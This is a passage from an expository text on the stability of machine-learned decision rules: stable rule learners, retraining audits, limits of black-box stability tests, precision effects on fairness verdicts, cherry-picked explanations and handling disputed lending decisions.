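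Averaging the rules can pull all the probabilities too close to the middle. This doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people. For a woman in first class who paid £30 and had no parents or children aboard, the seven rules give survival rates of 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, which average 64%. Yet 95% of the women in first and second class survived. A lender who refuses loans above a default probability of one sixth would first have to convert such averages into realistic probabilities.

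The researchers also compared SIRUS with six other rule learners on 19 datasets. Their stability measure is twice the number of shared rules divided by the combined length of the two lists, so two lists of three rules that share two score 4/6, or 0.67. These are some of the results for the German credit data:

| Learner | Number of rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree (CART) | 18 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
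| Short rule list (BRL) | 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Weighted rules from many trees (RuleFit) | 33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SIRUS | 20 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

SIRUS had the best average rank for stability across the datasets, and RuleFit had the best for error. But on the *Titanic* data, BRL was more stable than SIRUS, scoring 0.88 against 0.76, although it had the higher error, 0.21. On the mushroom and voting datasets, ordinary trees had a perfect stability score of 1. They needed only two to four rules there, probably because no other splits were nearly as good as the best ones.

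A test on chip-making data resembles the problem Turney's engineers had. The dataset has 590 measurements for each of 1,567 products, of which 104 failed. An ordinary tree had an error of 0.48, barely better than guessing. SIRUS had an error of 0.30, almost the same as a forest's 0.29, with six rules that used only five of the measurements. Four to five of the rules recurred when the researchers left out different parts of the data. Engineers could reasonably start investigating with those five measurements, although a rule can recur without pointing to a cause.

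Bénard and colleagues prove that, as the number of records grows, SIRUS becomes almost certain to return the same list of rules from two independent samples. The proof excludes cases where a rule's long-run share of trees exactly equals the threshold. A rule whose share is close to the threshold can therefore still appear in one list but not the next. Losing one of 20 averaged rules usually matters much less than replacing the first question in a tree.

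### Choosing a tree close to earlier ones

A lender who wants a single tree can train many and pick one that resembles the trees trained on earlier data. Dimitris Bertsimas and Vassilis Digalakis tested this approach in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*. Their motivating example was a hospital that trains its first tree on a small number of patients and retrains it as more records arrive.

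The researchers train one collection of trees on bootstrap samples of the first batch of records and a second on bootstrap samples of all the records. The trees vary in depth and minimum leaf size. For each tree in the second collection, they calculate its average distance from the trees in the first and its AUC on patients left out of training. They then discard a tree if another is better on one of these measures and at least as good on the other. The hospital can choose from the remaining trees, which numbered five on average and never more than nine.

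Their distance compares the paths from the top of each tree to its leaves, pairing them so that the total difference is as small as possible. If a cut-off moves slightly, the distance grows only slightly, unlike in Hara and Yoshida's measure. Two trees that divide cases into the same groups and make the same decisions have a distance of zero, even if they apply their tests in a different order.

In one example with records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, researchers trained an ordinary tree on half of the training records and another on all of them. The first tree had four levels and used five features, while the second had two levels and two features. The distance between them was 11.21% of the maximum possible. When the researchers selected for closeness instead, the distance was 0.18%. The two trees used the same features, and only one cut-off moved, by about 7% of the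 feature's range.

Across six health-care datasets, choosing the closest tree instead of the one with the highest AUC reduced the average distance by 38% and the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. The closest trees were also smaller, with about 44 questions and leaves instead of 56.

These averages compare two trees from the same shortlist, so they don't show what a lender would lose by giving up ordinary training. There might be no loss, because the closest tree had a higher average AUC than an ordinary tree on three of the six datasets. The 38% also results partly from how the researchers chose the closest tree, since they used the same distance that they report. The sarcoma example tests retraining more directly, but it is only one example.

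Selecting for closeness can also hide a real change. If a new fault appears in a factory, the best new tree may be far from all the old ones, but this method favours a tree that resembles them. Engineers who compare successive trees to detect faults, as Turney wanted, would need to check whether the more distant trees are now much more accurate.

### Choosing between close splits at random

Hara and Yoshida replace the greedy choice of the best-scoring split with a random draw in which

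probability of a split ∝ exp(score × weight)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the score is the number of records that the split would classify correctly. Suppose two splits score 90 and 89 and the weight is 0.1. The program chooses the first split with probability 52.5%. If losing a few records changes the scores to 85 and 86, this probability falls to 47.5%. A greedy program would switch from the first split to the second, but here the probabilities change by only five percentage points.

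If each run draws its own random numbers, the two runs will still choose different splits about half the time. To avoid this, the lender can use the same random numbers in both runs. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the first split if the number is below that split's probability. The two runs then choose different splits only if the number falls between the first split's two probabilities, 0.475 and 0.525, which happens 5% of the time.

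For larger numbers of splits, Hara and Yoshida's program draws a candidate split at random, along with a number between 0 and 1. It accepts the candidate if its probability is above that number, and otherwise draws again. When the program reuses the random numbers after a deletion, it tests the same candidates against the same numbers, so it usually accepts the same one. Each branch has its own sequence of random numbers, so extra draws in one branch don't affect the other.

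The weight controls the trade-off between stability and accuracy. In the example, a low weight of 0.1 works well when the only candidates are the two good splits. But suppose there are also 5,000 poor splits that each score 50. Each is only about 2% as likely to be chosen as the best split, but one of them would be chosen 98% of the time. A weight of 2 would make choosing a poor split practically impossible, but the probability of choosing the first good split would fall from 88% to 12% when the scores change, almost as abruptly as in the greedy switch.

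Hara and Yoshida's weight therefore rises with the number of possible splits and falls when the user accepts a larger loss of accuracy. This probably helps explain why, on two small datasets, the trees' sensitivity hardly changed until the accepted loss (a setting between 0.01 and 1) reached about 0.1. Above that, sensitivity fell, but so did accuracy on the training records.

With the setting at 0.3, they repeated the breast cancer test that left out a random 10% of the records. The program returned its original tree in 72 of 100 trials, compared with 10 for the greedy program. The next most common tree appeared 12 times and differed from the original only in a small part.

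On most of the six larger datasets, more stable trees were less accurate on the training records, but their loss of accuracy on new cases was limited. The exception was the cod-rna dataset described earlier. Hara and Yoshida also prove that average sensitivity falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Their accuracy guarantee is weaker for the fast version they tested, because it is relative only to the best tree with a single split.

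The rules now depend on a random draw, and an applicant could fairly object to that. The figure of 72 in 100 applies only when the seed stays fixed. A greedy tree also depends on chance, through which borrowers happen to be in the records, but a lender who can change the seed could keep retraining until it gets a tree it likes. Choosing and recording the seed before training would prevent this, though the decision on an application would still depend on the draw.

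### The same formula for policies

In reinforcement learning, entropy regularisation adds a bonus to the reward for choosing actions more randomly. The size of the bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's choices. If an agent chooses once among several options, the best policy under this new objective is

probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action / α)

This is Hara and Yoshida's formula with 1/α as the weight. The same formula applies to choices made in sequence if each value includes the bonuses the agent expects later.

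In the earlier two-route example, the agent switched from south to north when a small deduction lowered the south route's total from 100.1 to 99.9, just below the north route's 100.0. With α = 1, the agent takes the south route 52.5% of the time before the deduction and 47.5% afterwards.

This is the same reward for randomness used in Xu's earlier result, under which the policy changes by at most a constant times the change in the reward. The added randomness makes the agent less predictable and loses some reward. The loss is small in the example, about 0.05 out of 100, because the two routes are worth almost the same. But the agent would still choose an action worth 10 less than the best one about 1/22,000 as often as the best one, which may be too often if the action is dangerous.

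### Returning more than one answer

When two candidates are nearly tied, the learner can also return both. Soloff, Barber and Willett proposed a precise rule for this, the inflated argmax. (The argmax is the option with the highest score.) For a tolerance ε, it includes an option if changing the scores by a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of less than ε could put that option ahead of every other by at least ε/√2. With two options, it includes both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2.

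If the scores move by less than ε, the old and new answers are guaranteed to share at least one option. With two options, going from "only the first" to "only the second" would require the difference between the scores to change by at least 2ε/√2, and a movement of less than ε can't change it that much.

In the example of Set A and Set B, the difference between the scores is three times the distance between the penalty and 0.010. Suppose the lender keeps both sets when their scores differ by less than 0.001. It then keeps only Set B when the penalty is below about 0.0097, both sets when it is between about 0.0097 and 0.0103, and only Set A when it is higher. Raising the penalty from 0.0099 to 0.0101 therefore doesn't change the result, because the lender keeps both sets at either value.

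The method also works for individual decisions. Suppose a lender uses bagging on 1,000 records and treats an application as undecided when between 45% and 55% of the trees vote to refuse it. Changing a clear refusal to a clear approval requires the vote to shift by at least ten percentage points. Under the limit for bagging, for any applicant, at most 43 of the 1,000 records could cause such a shift if deleted individually. A simple majority vote gives no comparable protection to an applicant with 50.5% of the votes for refusal.

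In exchange for this guarantee, the lender sometimes gets an incomplete answer. When Set A and Set B disagree about an applicant, the lender needs another way to decide. Returning both options at every split in a tree would also soon produce too many trees to manage. If each of the seven questions in a three-level tree had one close rival, there could be 128 trees, even if the choice at the top didn't affect the options below.

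### Penalties that limit how far a model can move

Some models compute a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. For these models, the right penalty can rule out sudden jumps. Suppose the learner minimises

average loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The squared penalty is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. If the loss is also convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys), the whole objective has only one lowest point. Two distant sets of weights can't tie for best, as Set A and Set B did, because the point halfway between them would have a lower score than either.

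The curvature also limits the effect of deleting a record. Let D be the distance between the best weights with the record and the best weights without it. On the full data, the first set of weights must beat the second by at least λD². Without the record, the second must beat the first by at least λD². The two objectives differ only by the deleted record's loss, divided by n. If that loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of distance, then

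2λD² ≤ ρD / n, and so D ≤ ρ / (2λn)

With ρ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 1,000 records, deleting a record moves the weights by at most 0.05. Making the penalty ten times as strong, or using ten times as many records, lowers this limit to 0.005. This argument also leads to Bousquet and Elisseeff's limit for support vector machines.

The argument requires the learner to find the exact minimum, using the same λ and dividing the total loss by the same n before and after the deletion. The loss must be convex, which excludes scoring each prediction as 0 or 1 and generally excludes neural networks. The penalty must be strongly convex, which excludes Lasso's penalty on absolute values and a fixed penalty per rule.

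A lender could apply the idea to rules by fixing a list of candidate rules in advance and learning a weight for each. The weights would then change gradually. But the squared penalty rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so nearly all the candidates would stay in the formula and the lender would no longer have a short list. Learning weights may not be worthwhile anyway, because when Bénard and colleagues replaced the simple average in SIRUS with learned weights, accuracy hardly improved and stability could fall significantly.

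A stronger penalty also pulls the scores towards zero. If it halves the possible change in a score but also halves the score's distance from the threshold, the decision is no safer. Before relying on the limit on score changes, a lender therefore has to compare it with how far the new model's scores are from the threshold. An extremely strong penalty gives every applicant almost the same score, which makes the model very stable but useless.

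### Stability without accuracy

A learner that always returns the rule "refuse everyone" is perfectly stable, but it learns nothing from the data. *Optimal Survival Trees* shows a less extreme version of this problem in its simulations of survival times. The simulations compared pairs of trees trained on separate samples from the same population, measuring how similarly the two trees in each pair grouped people.

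Trees trained on 100 or 200 records resembled each other more than trees trained on 500, but they were less accurate. In simulations where most deaths were observed, the optimised trees trained on 100 records predicted survival curves that were about 9% closer to the truth than a single curve for everyone. Those trained on 500 records predicted curves that were about 41% closer.

In these simulations, cutting a sample from 500 records to 100 would have made the trees more stable but their predictions worse. The smaller samples led to smaller trees, which have fewer splits that can differ. With 100 records, about a third of the trees from the most stable method had fewer than two splits. In samples of more than 1,000 records, stability and accuracy rose together.

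## Auditing rules that may change when a model is retrained

A lender that has adopted a more stable learner still has to check how stable its rules have become, and an outside auditor may want to check this too. Both have to decide what to examine first, because a good result for the current model doesn't establish anything about the model that replaces it next year.

### The model, the learner and the explanation

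An organisation can audit a frozen model, one it has finished training and no longer changes, by running it on cases with known outcomes. Suppose a lender's current decision tree is wrong on 10% of 2,000 recent loans and refuses men and women at nearly the same rate. These results hold for that tree and similar applicants, however unstable the learning algorithm is, but they don't carry over to the next tree. A new tree with the same error rate could decide up to 20% of applications differently, and most of the applicants it newly refuses could be of the same sex.

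An auditor can audit the learning algorithm by training many models and comparing them. If 29 of 30 retrained trees refuse men and women at similar rates, the next one probably will too. But the tree in use may be one of the exceptions, so the auditor still has to test it directly.

An audit of an explanation checks whether the explanation describes a particular model correctly. Extracted rules that match 94% of a model's answers describe that model well, even if the model is inaccurate or the learner would never produce it again. The SHAP experiments showed that an explanation can vary while the model stays fixed, so an unstable explanation isn't evidence of an unstable learner.

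When the lender replaces its model, the auditor has to test the new model and its explanation from scratch, but earlier results about the learner remain useful as long as the lender keeps using it and the new records resemble the old ones.

### Retraining in a fixed order

An auditor who changes the seed, the records and the objective all at once can't tell which of them changed the rules. It is better to add one source of variation at a time:

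1. Fix the records, code, software versions and seed, and train twice. If the two models differ, something else is varying, and the auditor has to find it or count it as noise.
2. Change only the seed. This gives the disagreement that chance alone produces.
3. Remove some records at random, using several seeds. It also helps to remove records that the lender might really have lacked, such as those from one branch.
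4. Restore the records and vary the weights in the objective within the range that the lender can justify. If the lender estimates that a bad loan costs between four and six times as much as a wrongly refused one, the auditor tests that whole range.
5. Compare all the models on the same recent cases, which none of them used in training. The comparison covers accuracy, decisions, the written rules and the results for each group.
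6. Report the range of every measure, including the least favourable run.

An invented set of results for the lender might look like this:

| What varied | Error rate | Decisions that differ from the current tree | Trees with the same first question | Gap between men's and women's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0% | 2 of 2 | 2.0 points |
| Seed | 9.8–10.3% | 0–3% | 28 of 30 | 1.6–2.7 points |
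| Seed and 1% of records | 9.7–10.5% | 1–9% | 21 of 30 | 0.9–4.1 points |
| Seed and cost ratio | 9.6–11.8% | 4–16% | 17 of 30 | 0.5–6.3 points |

If the lender allows a gap of at most five points between men and women, some justifiable cost ratios lead to trees that break this limit, even though the error rate alone would give little cause for concern. The lender should therefore settle the cost ratio before worrying about the seed.

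Group results can change in real audits too. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) retrained small neural networks with a new seed on four public datasets. Retraining changed 6 of 60 verdicts about fairness, such as whether the gap between groups was within five percentage points.

### What 30 unchanged verdicts establish

Suppose that the lender's current tree passes a fairness test, and so do all 30 retrained trees. The verdict could still change fairly often. If each retraining changes it with probability q, then

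probability of no change in 30 independent retrainings = (1 − q)³⁰

If each retraining run has probability q of changing the verdict, the probability that 30 runs all leave it unchanged is (1 − q)^30. This probability is 5% when q is about 9.5%, so 30 unchanged verdicts let the auditor rule out only rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The auditor needs 59 unchanged verdicts to bring this limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If one of the 30 verdicts changes, the limit rises to about 14.9%.

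These limits apply to one verdict at a time. If the auditor checks 20 verdicts and wants all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction is to replace 0.05 with 0.05/20. If a verdict then stays the same in all 30 retrainings, the upper limit on how often retraining changes it is about 18%.

The limits also cover only what the auditor varied. Thirty runs on the same 1,000 loans with different seeds show how often a new seed changes the verdict, and thirty runs with random deletions do the same for deletions. Neither experiment shows what would happen with 1,000 different loans, because every run depends on the same original sample.

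### The limits of black-box tests

Can an auditor get around this problem by retraining more often or choosing the deletions more cleverly? Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, prove that this often isn't possible. They call a learner stable if removing one of n training records rarely changes its prediction for a new case by much:

P(|prediction with n records − prediction with n − 1 records| > ε) ≤ δ

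The probability is taken over randomly drawn training records, a random new case and a random seed, and both runs use the same seed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, for example, an applicant's predicted probability of default must change by ten percentage points or less at least 90% of the time.

In a black-box test, the auditor can run the learner but can't read its code. The auditor may use real, resampled or invented records, and may choose each experiment based on earlier results. Kim and Barber require that the test certify an unstable learner as stable with probability at most α, whatever the learner and the population. They also assume that the records are independent draws from one population and that their order doesn't affect the learner's output.

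Let δ* be the learner's true rate of large changes, and let κ be roughly the number of separate training sets of size n that the available data can fill. If the features and outcomes can each take any value on a continuous scale, then for any stable learner

probability of certifying it ≤ α × [(1 − δ*) / (1 − δ)]^κ

Suppose the lender has 1,000 loans and wants to certify a learner that trains on all of them, so κ is 1. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, even a learner that never changes its predictions has at most a 5.6% chance (0.05/0.9) of being certified. An unstable learner may have a 5% chance, so the test is hardly better than certifying at random.

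An artificial example shows where this limit comes from. A second learner behaves exactly like the first, except that it returns a completely different model when it receives 1,000 records that include a loan of exactly £7,316.42. Loans of this amount are just common enough to appear in slightly more than 10% of random samples of 1,000, so the second learner is unstable. In nearly 90% of cases, the auditor's own sample contains no such loan. The auditor has no reason to try that amount, so both learners produce the same results in those cases. Any test that certifies the first learner with probability P must therefore certify the second with probability of about 0.9P. Since that can't exceed 5%, P can't exceed about 5.6%.

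More data does help. Kim and Barber analyse a simple test that divides the records into separate sets of size n. For each set, the auditor trains the learner with and without one record and compares the two predictions for a new case. The lender needs about 30,000 loans to make 30 sets. If none of the sets shows a large change, the auditor can certify a δ of about 9.5%, by the same arithmetic as before. When κ is a whole number and the allowed rate δ is no higher than this limit, no black-box test with the same guarantee is more likely to certify a stable learner.

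With only 1,000 loans, the lender could run this test on 30 sets of 33. That would measure the learner's stability when it trains on 33 loans, which may be very different from its stability when it trains on 1,000.

Inspecting the models that the learner returns barely helps. Kim and Barber prove nearly the same limit for an auditor who can read every fitted model, and even for one who knows that they are all linear formulas. An auditor may be able to read all of a lender's decision trees and still not know how the learner would respond to records that nobody has tried.

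The first version of the theorem doesn't cover data with only a few possible values, such as yes/no features and outcomes. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend it to such data and to auditors with limited computing time. With the same α and δ, an auditor who has time for only ten training runs on 1,000 records has at most a 14% chance of certifying a perfectly stable learner, however much data is available.

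An auditor can make up for limited data by trying every possible kind of record if there are few of them. Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 combinations, but thirty allow more than a billion. With thirty features, 30,000 training runs of 1,000 records each would cover at most 3% of the combinations. If the lender also has no applications beyond its 1,000 loans, the auditor has at most a 5.7% chance of certifying a perfectly stable learner with those runs.

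These theorems are strict because the audit must guard against every possible learner, including one that reacts to a single loan amount. An auditor who knows how the learner works can rule that out. For example, deleting a record affects a nearest-neighbour classifier only near that record, and the limit for bagging holds whatever trees the lender combines. Luo and Barber suggest studying learners that are only partly unknown, such as a complex program that builds features for a simple regression.

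Another option, suggested by Kim and Barber, is to test only whether a learner is stable when one random record is added to the particular records the lender already has. This may be easier to establish, but they leave it as an open question.

The retraining test is still useful for finding instability, because a single run that reverses an important decision shows that the reversal can happen. When all the runs agree, the auditor should report which changes they covered and the highest reversal rate consistent with the results, but shouldn't describe the learner as certified.

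### Estimating consistency from several models

An organisation may not need to certify the whole learner if it can identify the individual decisions that are likely to change. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score for this purpose. It uses an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the organisation averages:

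consistency score = |average prediction − 0.5| − average change after small changes to the input

The first term, the margin, measures how far the average prediction lies from the decision threshold. To calculate the second, the program makes many small random changes to the case and records how much each model's prediction moves. Here are three invented applicants:

| Applicant | Average predicted probability of default | Margin | Average change | Score |
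|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If the lender sends every case with a score below 0.20 to a loan officer, the officer reviews B and C. B's prediction is far from the threshold, but small changes to the application move it a lot. (One passage in the paper states this rule the wrong way round, but its algorithm and results fit the version given here.)

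Banerjee and colleagues prove that a case with a high score under the average of all the good models will probably also get a high score from a small ensemble. The probability rises with the number of models and the number of small changes. The proof assumes that every good model's prediction for the case is within a fixed distance of the average, and that predictions change smoothly around the case. The first assumption limits how much the good models can disagree about the case, which is part of what an auditor wants to find out.

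The guarantee is also weak for small ensembles. Suppose every good model is within 0.1 of the average and the small changes have little effect on predictions. The probability that the score falls short by more than 0.1 is then at most about 5% with 30 models and at most about 57% with ten. For a shortfall of 0.01, the tolerance the researchers used in their experiments, even 30 models give no guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is conservative and rely on experiments to show how well small ensembles work.

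They fine-tuned language models on four datasets covering film reviews, pairs of sentences, incomes and bank marketing. For each task, they trained many models with different seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the best. From these they drew 500 smaller ensembles of each size and compared their results with those of the full 100.

The task they describe in most detail is deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong predictions escaped human review. The share fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100, so most of the improvement came from the first few models. To get these results, the researchers let the system send reviewers a share of cases up to 15 percentage points higher than the ensemble's error rate. The full ensemble was wrong on about 17% of cases, so reviewers might have had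 to check almost a third of them.

The researchers drew the smaller ensembles from the same 100 models that formed the benchmark, so an ensemble of 30 made up almost a third of the benchmark. This overlap makes close agreement more likely than it would be with 30 newly trained models. The experiments also varied only the seed, so they don't show whether the score predicts changes after a lender adds or removes records.

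A high score suggests that the ensemble's decision will last, but it can hide disagreement among the models that matters to a lender who uses only one of them. If five models all predict a default probability of 0.80, the margin is 0.30. If four predict 0.99 and one predicts 0.04, the average and the margin are the same, although one of the five would approve the loan.

The method also doesn't suit a single decision tree very well, because a tree's prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off and then jumps, which violates the smoothness assumption. A lender could still calculate the score for an ensemble of trees, but the theorem wouldn't apply. As with self-consistency, a high score doesn't mean the prediction is correct.

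### The same model, computed differently

Even a frozen model can give different answers on different computers. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they round the results of long calculations. If two computers round differently, their scores for the same applicant may differ slightly. The decision can change only if this difference is at least as large as the distance between the score and the threshold.

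Zhang and Chu tested whether such differences can alter a fairness audit. They kept the models, records, thresholds and audit code the same and varied only how the computer ran each model. The tests covered logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees (many small trees whose outputs add up to a score) and two language models with 4 billion and 24 billion weights. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

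The first set of tests changed only the arithmetic. The researchers used a 64-bit number format as the reference for most models. Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions. TF32, a faster setting that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one type of graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both, so the people affected depended partly on the hardware and its software.

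None of these changes altered any of the 312 audit verdicts in the tests the researchers had specified in advance, which gave every record equal weight. The verdicts covered gaps between groups, statistical significance and model rankings. When the researchers weighted the census records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just over the 0.05 limit.

The errors can also be biased in one direction. On an Apple processor, one program's default setting cuts off the last digits instead of rounding them. This truncation changed 31 of the small neural network's employment decisions, all in the same direction, and 27 were about men. Because the numbers are so small, Zhang and Chu treat this as an illustration of how the effect works, not as evidence of a general disparity.

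The second set of tests used settings that organisations choose to make models faster and cheaper to run. These can also round the model's weights or use different software, so any effect belongs to the whole configuration. The most striking result came from the larger language model, which predicted whether people were employed. One configuration used FP8, a format that stores each number in only eight bits:

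| Measure | Strict 32-bit reference | FP8 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Gap between men's and women's selection rates | 0.0567 | 0.0417 |
| Larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates | 0.0515 | 0.0394 |

With a limit of 0.05, the reference failed both tests and the FP8 configuration passed both. Audit results for one version would therefore not apply to the other, even though both started from the same trained model.

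The result doesn't show that FP8 made the model fairer. When the researchers adjusted the threshold so that both versions selected the same number of people, the gap in selection rates under FP8 was 0.0541, which fails the test. The other gap stayed below the limit, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. With survey weights, the reference version already passed the second test. Both of the reference version's gaps were within their margins of error of 0.05, so another sample of people could have changed either verdict.

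The researchers chose the limit of 0.05 themselves as a diagnostic standard. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that compares groups' selection rates. The model classified people's employment status as a stand-in for hiring, and nobody used it to make hiring decisions. Zhang and Chu conclude that ordinary changes in precision do not routinely reverse fairness audits.

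Simple rules are less prone to these effects. Changing only the arithmetic altered no decisions by the logistic regression or the boosted trees. A scoring system that adds small whole numbers gives exact results even in BF16, a common 16-bit format. But BF16 stores both 19,950 and 20,000 as 19,968, so a rule for incomes below 20,000 could miss an applicant who earns 19,950. A lender can avoid this by storing amounts of money in a more precise format.

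Zhang and Chu recommend that an audit report record the hardware, software versions and number formats. The auditor should run the model at least twice in every configuration that the organisation may use, and report the range of results separately from the sampling margin of error. On one processor, running the smaller language model with strict 32-bit arithmetic cost about $42 per million decisions, compared with about $10 for TF32. For a tree or a short rule list, such a check would cost almost nothing.

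### Choosing which result to report

An organisation that trains a model many times can choose to show an auditor only the version that performs best on the audit. Suppose that each retrained model has a 20% chance of passing a fairness test. If the organisation trains ten models independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An auditor who sees only a model that passed may think that the training procedure usually produces such models.

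A lender can legitimately look for a model that treats groups more equally, as the researchers who built the RisCanvi scoring systems did. The lender then has to test the chosen model on new cases, because the model may have passed the first test by luck. The lender also has to disclose the other nine runs if it makes any claim about the learner.

Explanations offer the same freedom. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what changes would have led the model to decide the other way. In an example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a lender tells a rejected applicant that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. The model would also have accepted her if her record had listed her as male. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have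 given her the one that changed only her sex.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the criterion the provider actually uses. They ask whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking at different levels of access.

An auditor who has the full code, models, seeds and stated criterion can reproduce the explanations and check that each one ranks first by that criterion. In one test on census records, a provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes but actually avoided those that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The false claim went undetected in the first ten cases, because an equally short explanation that avoided those attributes was always available, but it was detectable in 8 of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who sampled ten cases at random would miss it about 43% of the time,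 and would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of detecting it.

An auditor who reproduces the provider's explanation exactly can confirm that the stated procedure produces it. However, the provider may have tried several criteria and disclosed one that made its preferred explanation look best, and the auditor can't rule this out by reproducing the result.

If the auditor doesn't know the seeds, random variation can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues used many seeds to compare explanations that could change any feature with explanations that had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, even though the restriction leaves fewer options. The search program stops at the first explanation that works, so its results depend heavily on chance. Detecting manipulation from the explanations alone is practically impossible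 under almost all realistic conditions. The researchers therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to detect manipulation afterwards.

For a lender's rules, such a procedure would set the number of retraining runs, the range of each weight, the groups and tests, the method for choosing the final model and the criterion for explanations. Zhang and Chu argue that the auditor should choose the computing configurations, because an organisation could otherwise list only the ones that pass. The same reasoning applies to seeds and explanations.

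By the time the organisation makes a declaration, it may already know from earlier private runs which seed gives a favourable model. One remedy is to freeze the data and code, then take the seed from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw. The organisation can still explore other settings afterwards if it labels those results as exploratory. Zhang and Chu label their own analyses this way, but they note that the only evidence for when they made their plans is their own record of changes to the project's files.

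## Relying on learned rules in decisions about people

An audit can show how often retraining changes a lender's rules. How much change the lender can accept depends on what it uses the rules for.

A lender may only need an accurate prediction of total defaults, to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. Two decision trees that each predict 400 defaults among 10,000 borrowers serve this purpose equally well, even if they predict that different people will default.

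An average disagreement rate doesn't show how unevenly the changed decisions are spread across applicants. To decide one person's application, the lender also has to know how consistent the decision is for that applicant.

Some readers treat rules as knowledge of causes, as Turney's engineers did. The written rules then have to be stable, because readers act on the features they name. Stability isn't enough, though, because a feature can predict an outcome in every retrained model without influencing it. Engineers can check a suspect machine by running some batches without it. Singh and Castillo argue that scores from the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi should not drive rehabilitation programmes, because the tool predicts risk in the absence of any intervention. A prison that wants to know whether a course would lower someone's risk needs a model built to estimate that effect.

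### Stable rules can be wrong or unfair

A rule that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, and the RisCanvi model now in use comes close to doing this. By Singh and Castillo's figures, it flagged only about 8% of the people released in 2019 as likely reoffenders. About 29% of those released returned to prison for a new crime within five years, and the model had not flagged 84.3% of those who returned.

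A stable rule can also be unfair because of the outcome it is trained to predict. Some risk tools learn from new arrests instead of new prison sentences. Singh and Castillo note that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk for some groups. If police then watch those groups more closely, the next training records will contain even more of their arrests. A more stable learner would reproduce this bias more consistently.

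### Finding the disputed cases

An organisation can find the people whose decisions depend on the choice of model by calculating each person's conflict ratio, which is the share of models that give the less common prediction, among those that perform almost equally well. If the ratio is 0.1, two models drawn at random from a large collection have an 18% chance of disagreeing about the person, and the chance rises to 48% if the ratio is 0.4.

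Frohnapfel and colleagues also define δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. A lender that sends all such applicants to a loan officer can use it to estimate the number of reviews. If 12% of applicants have a ratio above 0.3, the loan officer would review 1,200 of every 10,000 applications.

Calculating these measures doesn't require a complete list of good models. In a test on American census data, the researchers trained 253 trees to predict whether people had a job, varying the trees' settings and seeds. Training all the trees on the same 7,000 records revealed the fewest disputed cases. Training them on bootstrap samples of those records revealed about as many as training them on entirely new records. A lender with no spare data can therefore learn a lot by resampling the records it has.

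The conflict ratio depends on which models count as good. In the census test, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, and the researchers accepted any tree within ten percentage points of it. Few lenders would consider a tree with about 68% accuracy equally good, and a narrower margin might produce fewer conflicts.

### Averaging, random selection and human review

Suppose that 70% of the good models predict default for each applicant in a group, and that 70% of the group would default. A lender that averages the models' votes refuses the whole group, which is the right decision for 70% of the applicants. Picking a model at random for each applicant gives the right decision 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

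Experiments also show this loss of accuracy. Haghighat and colleagues trained 25 good models on each of four public datasets and compared ways of combining them. Random selection was between 0.95% and 4.16% less accurate than averaging the predicted probabilities. With random selection, an applicant who applied twice in one day could also get two different answers. Singh and Castillo cite research in which people affected by such decisions often disliked randomisation.

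A lender that replaces its single readable rule set with an average of several models may not gain accuracy. The best single model, chosen on separate validation records, beat the average on three of the four datasets, though by less than half a percent on two of them.

A third option is to let the model abstain. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations use conflict ratios to identify highly disputed cases and involve a person in deciding them. This helps if the reviewer has relevant information that the models lack, such as the terms of an applicant's new job. Otherwise, the decision may depend on which loan officer reviews the file instead of which model the lender trained.

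Reviewers also make systematic errors. Singh and Castillo cite work by Portela and colleagues showing that laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. The same research found that assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model. An overruled score can still have influence, though. Singh and Castillo mention press reports that evaluation teams lowered some high RisCanvi scores and explained why, but prosecutors still cited the tool's score to oppose release.

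### Reconciling the models

Haghighat and colleagues propose correcting the models until they agree. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, uses validation records with known outcomes:

1. Find the two models whose predicted probabilities differ most.
2. Collect the cases where one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than a set amount.
3. Check which of the two models predicts worse on those cases.
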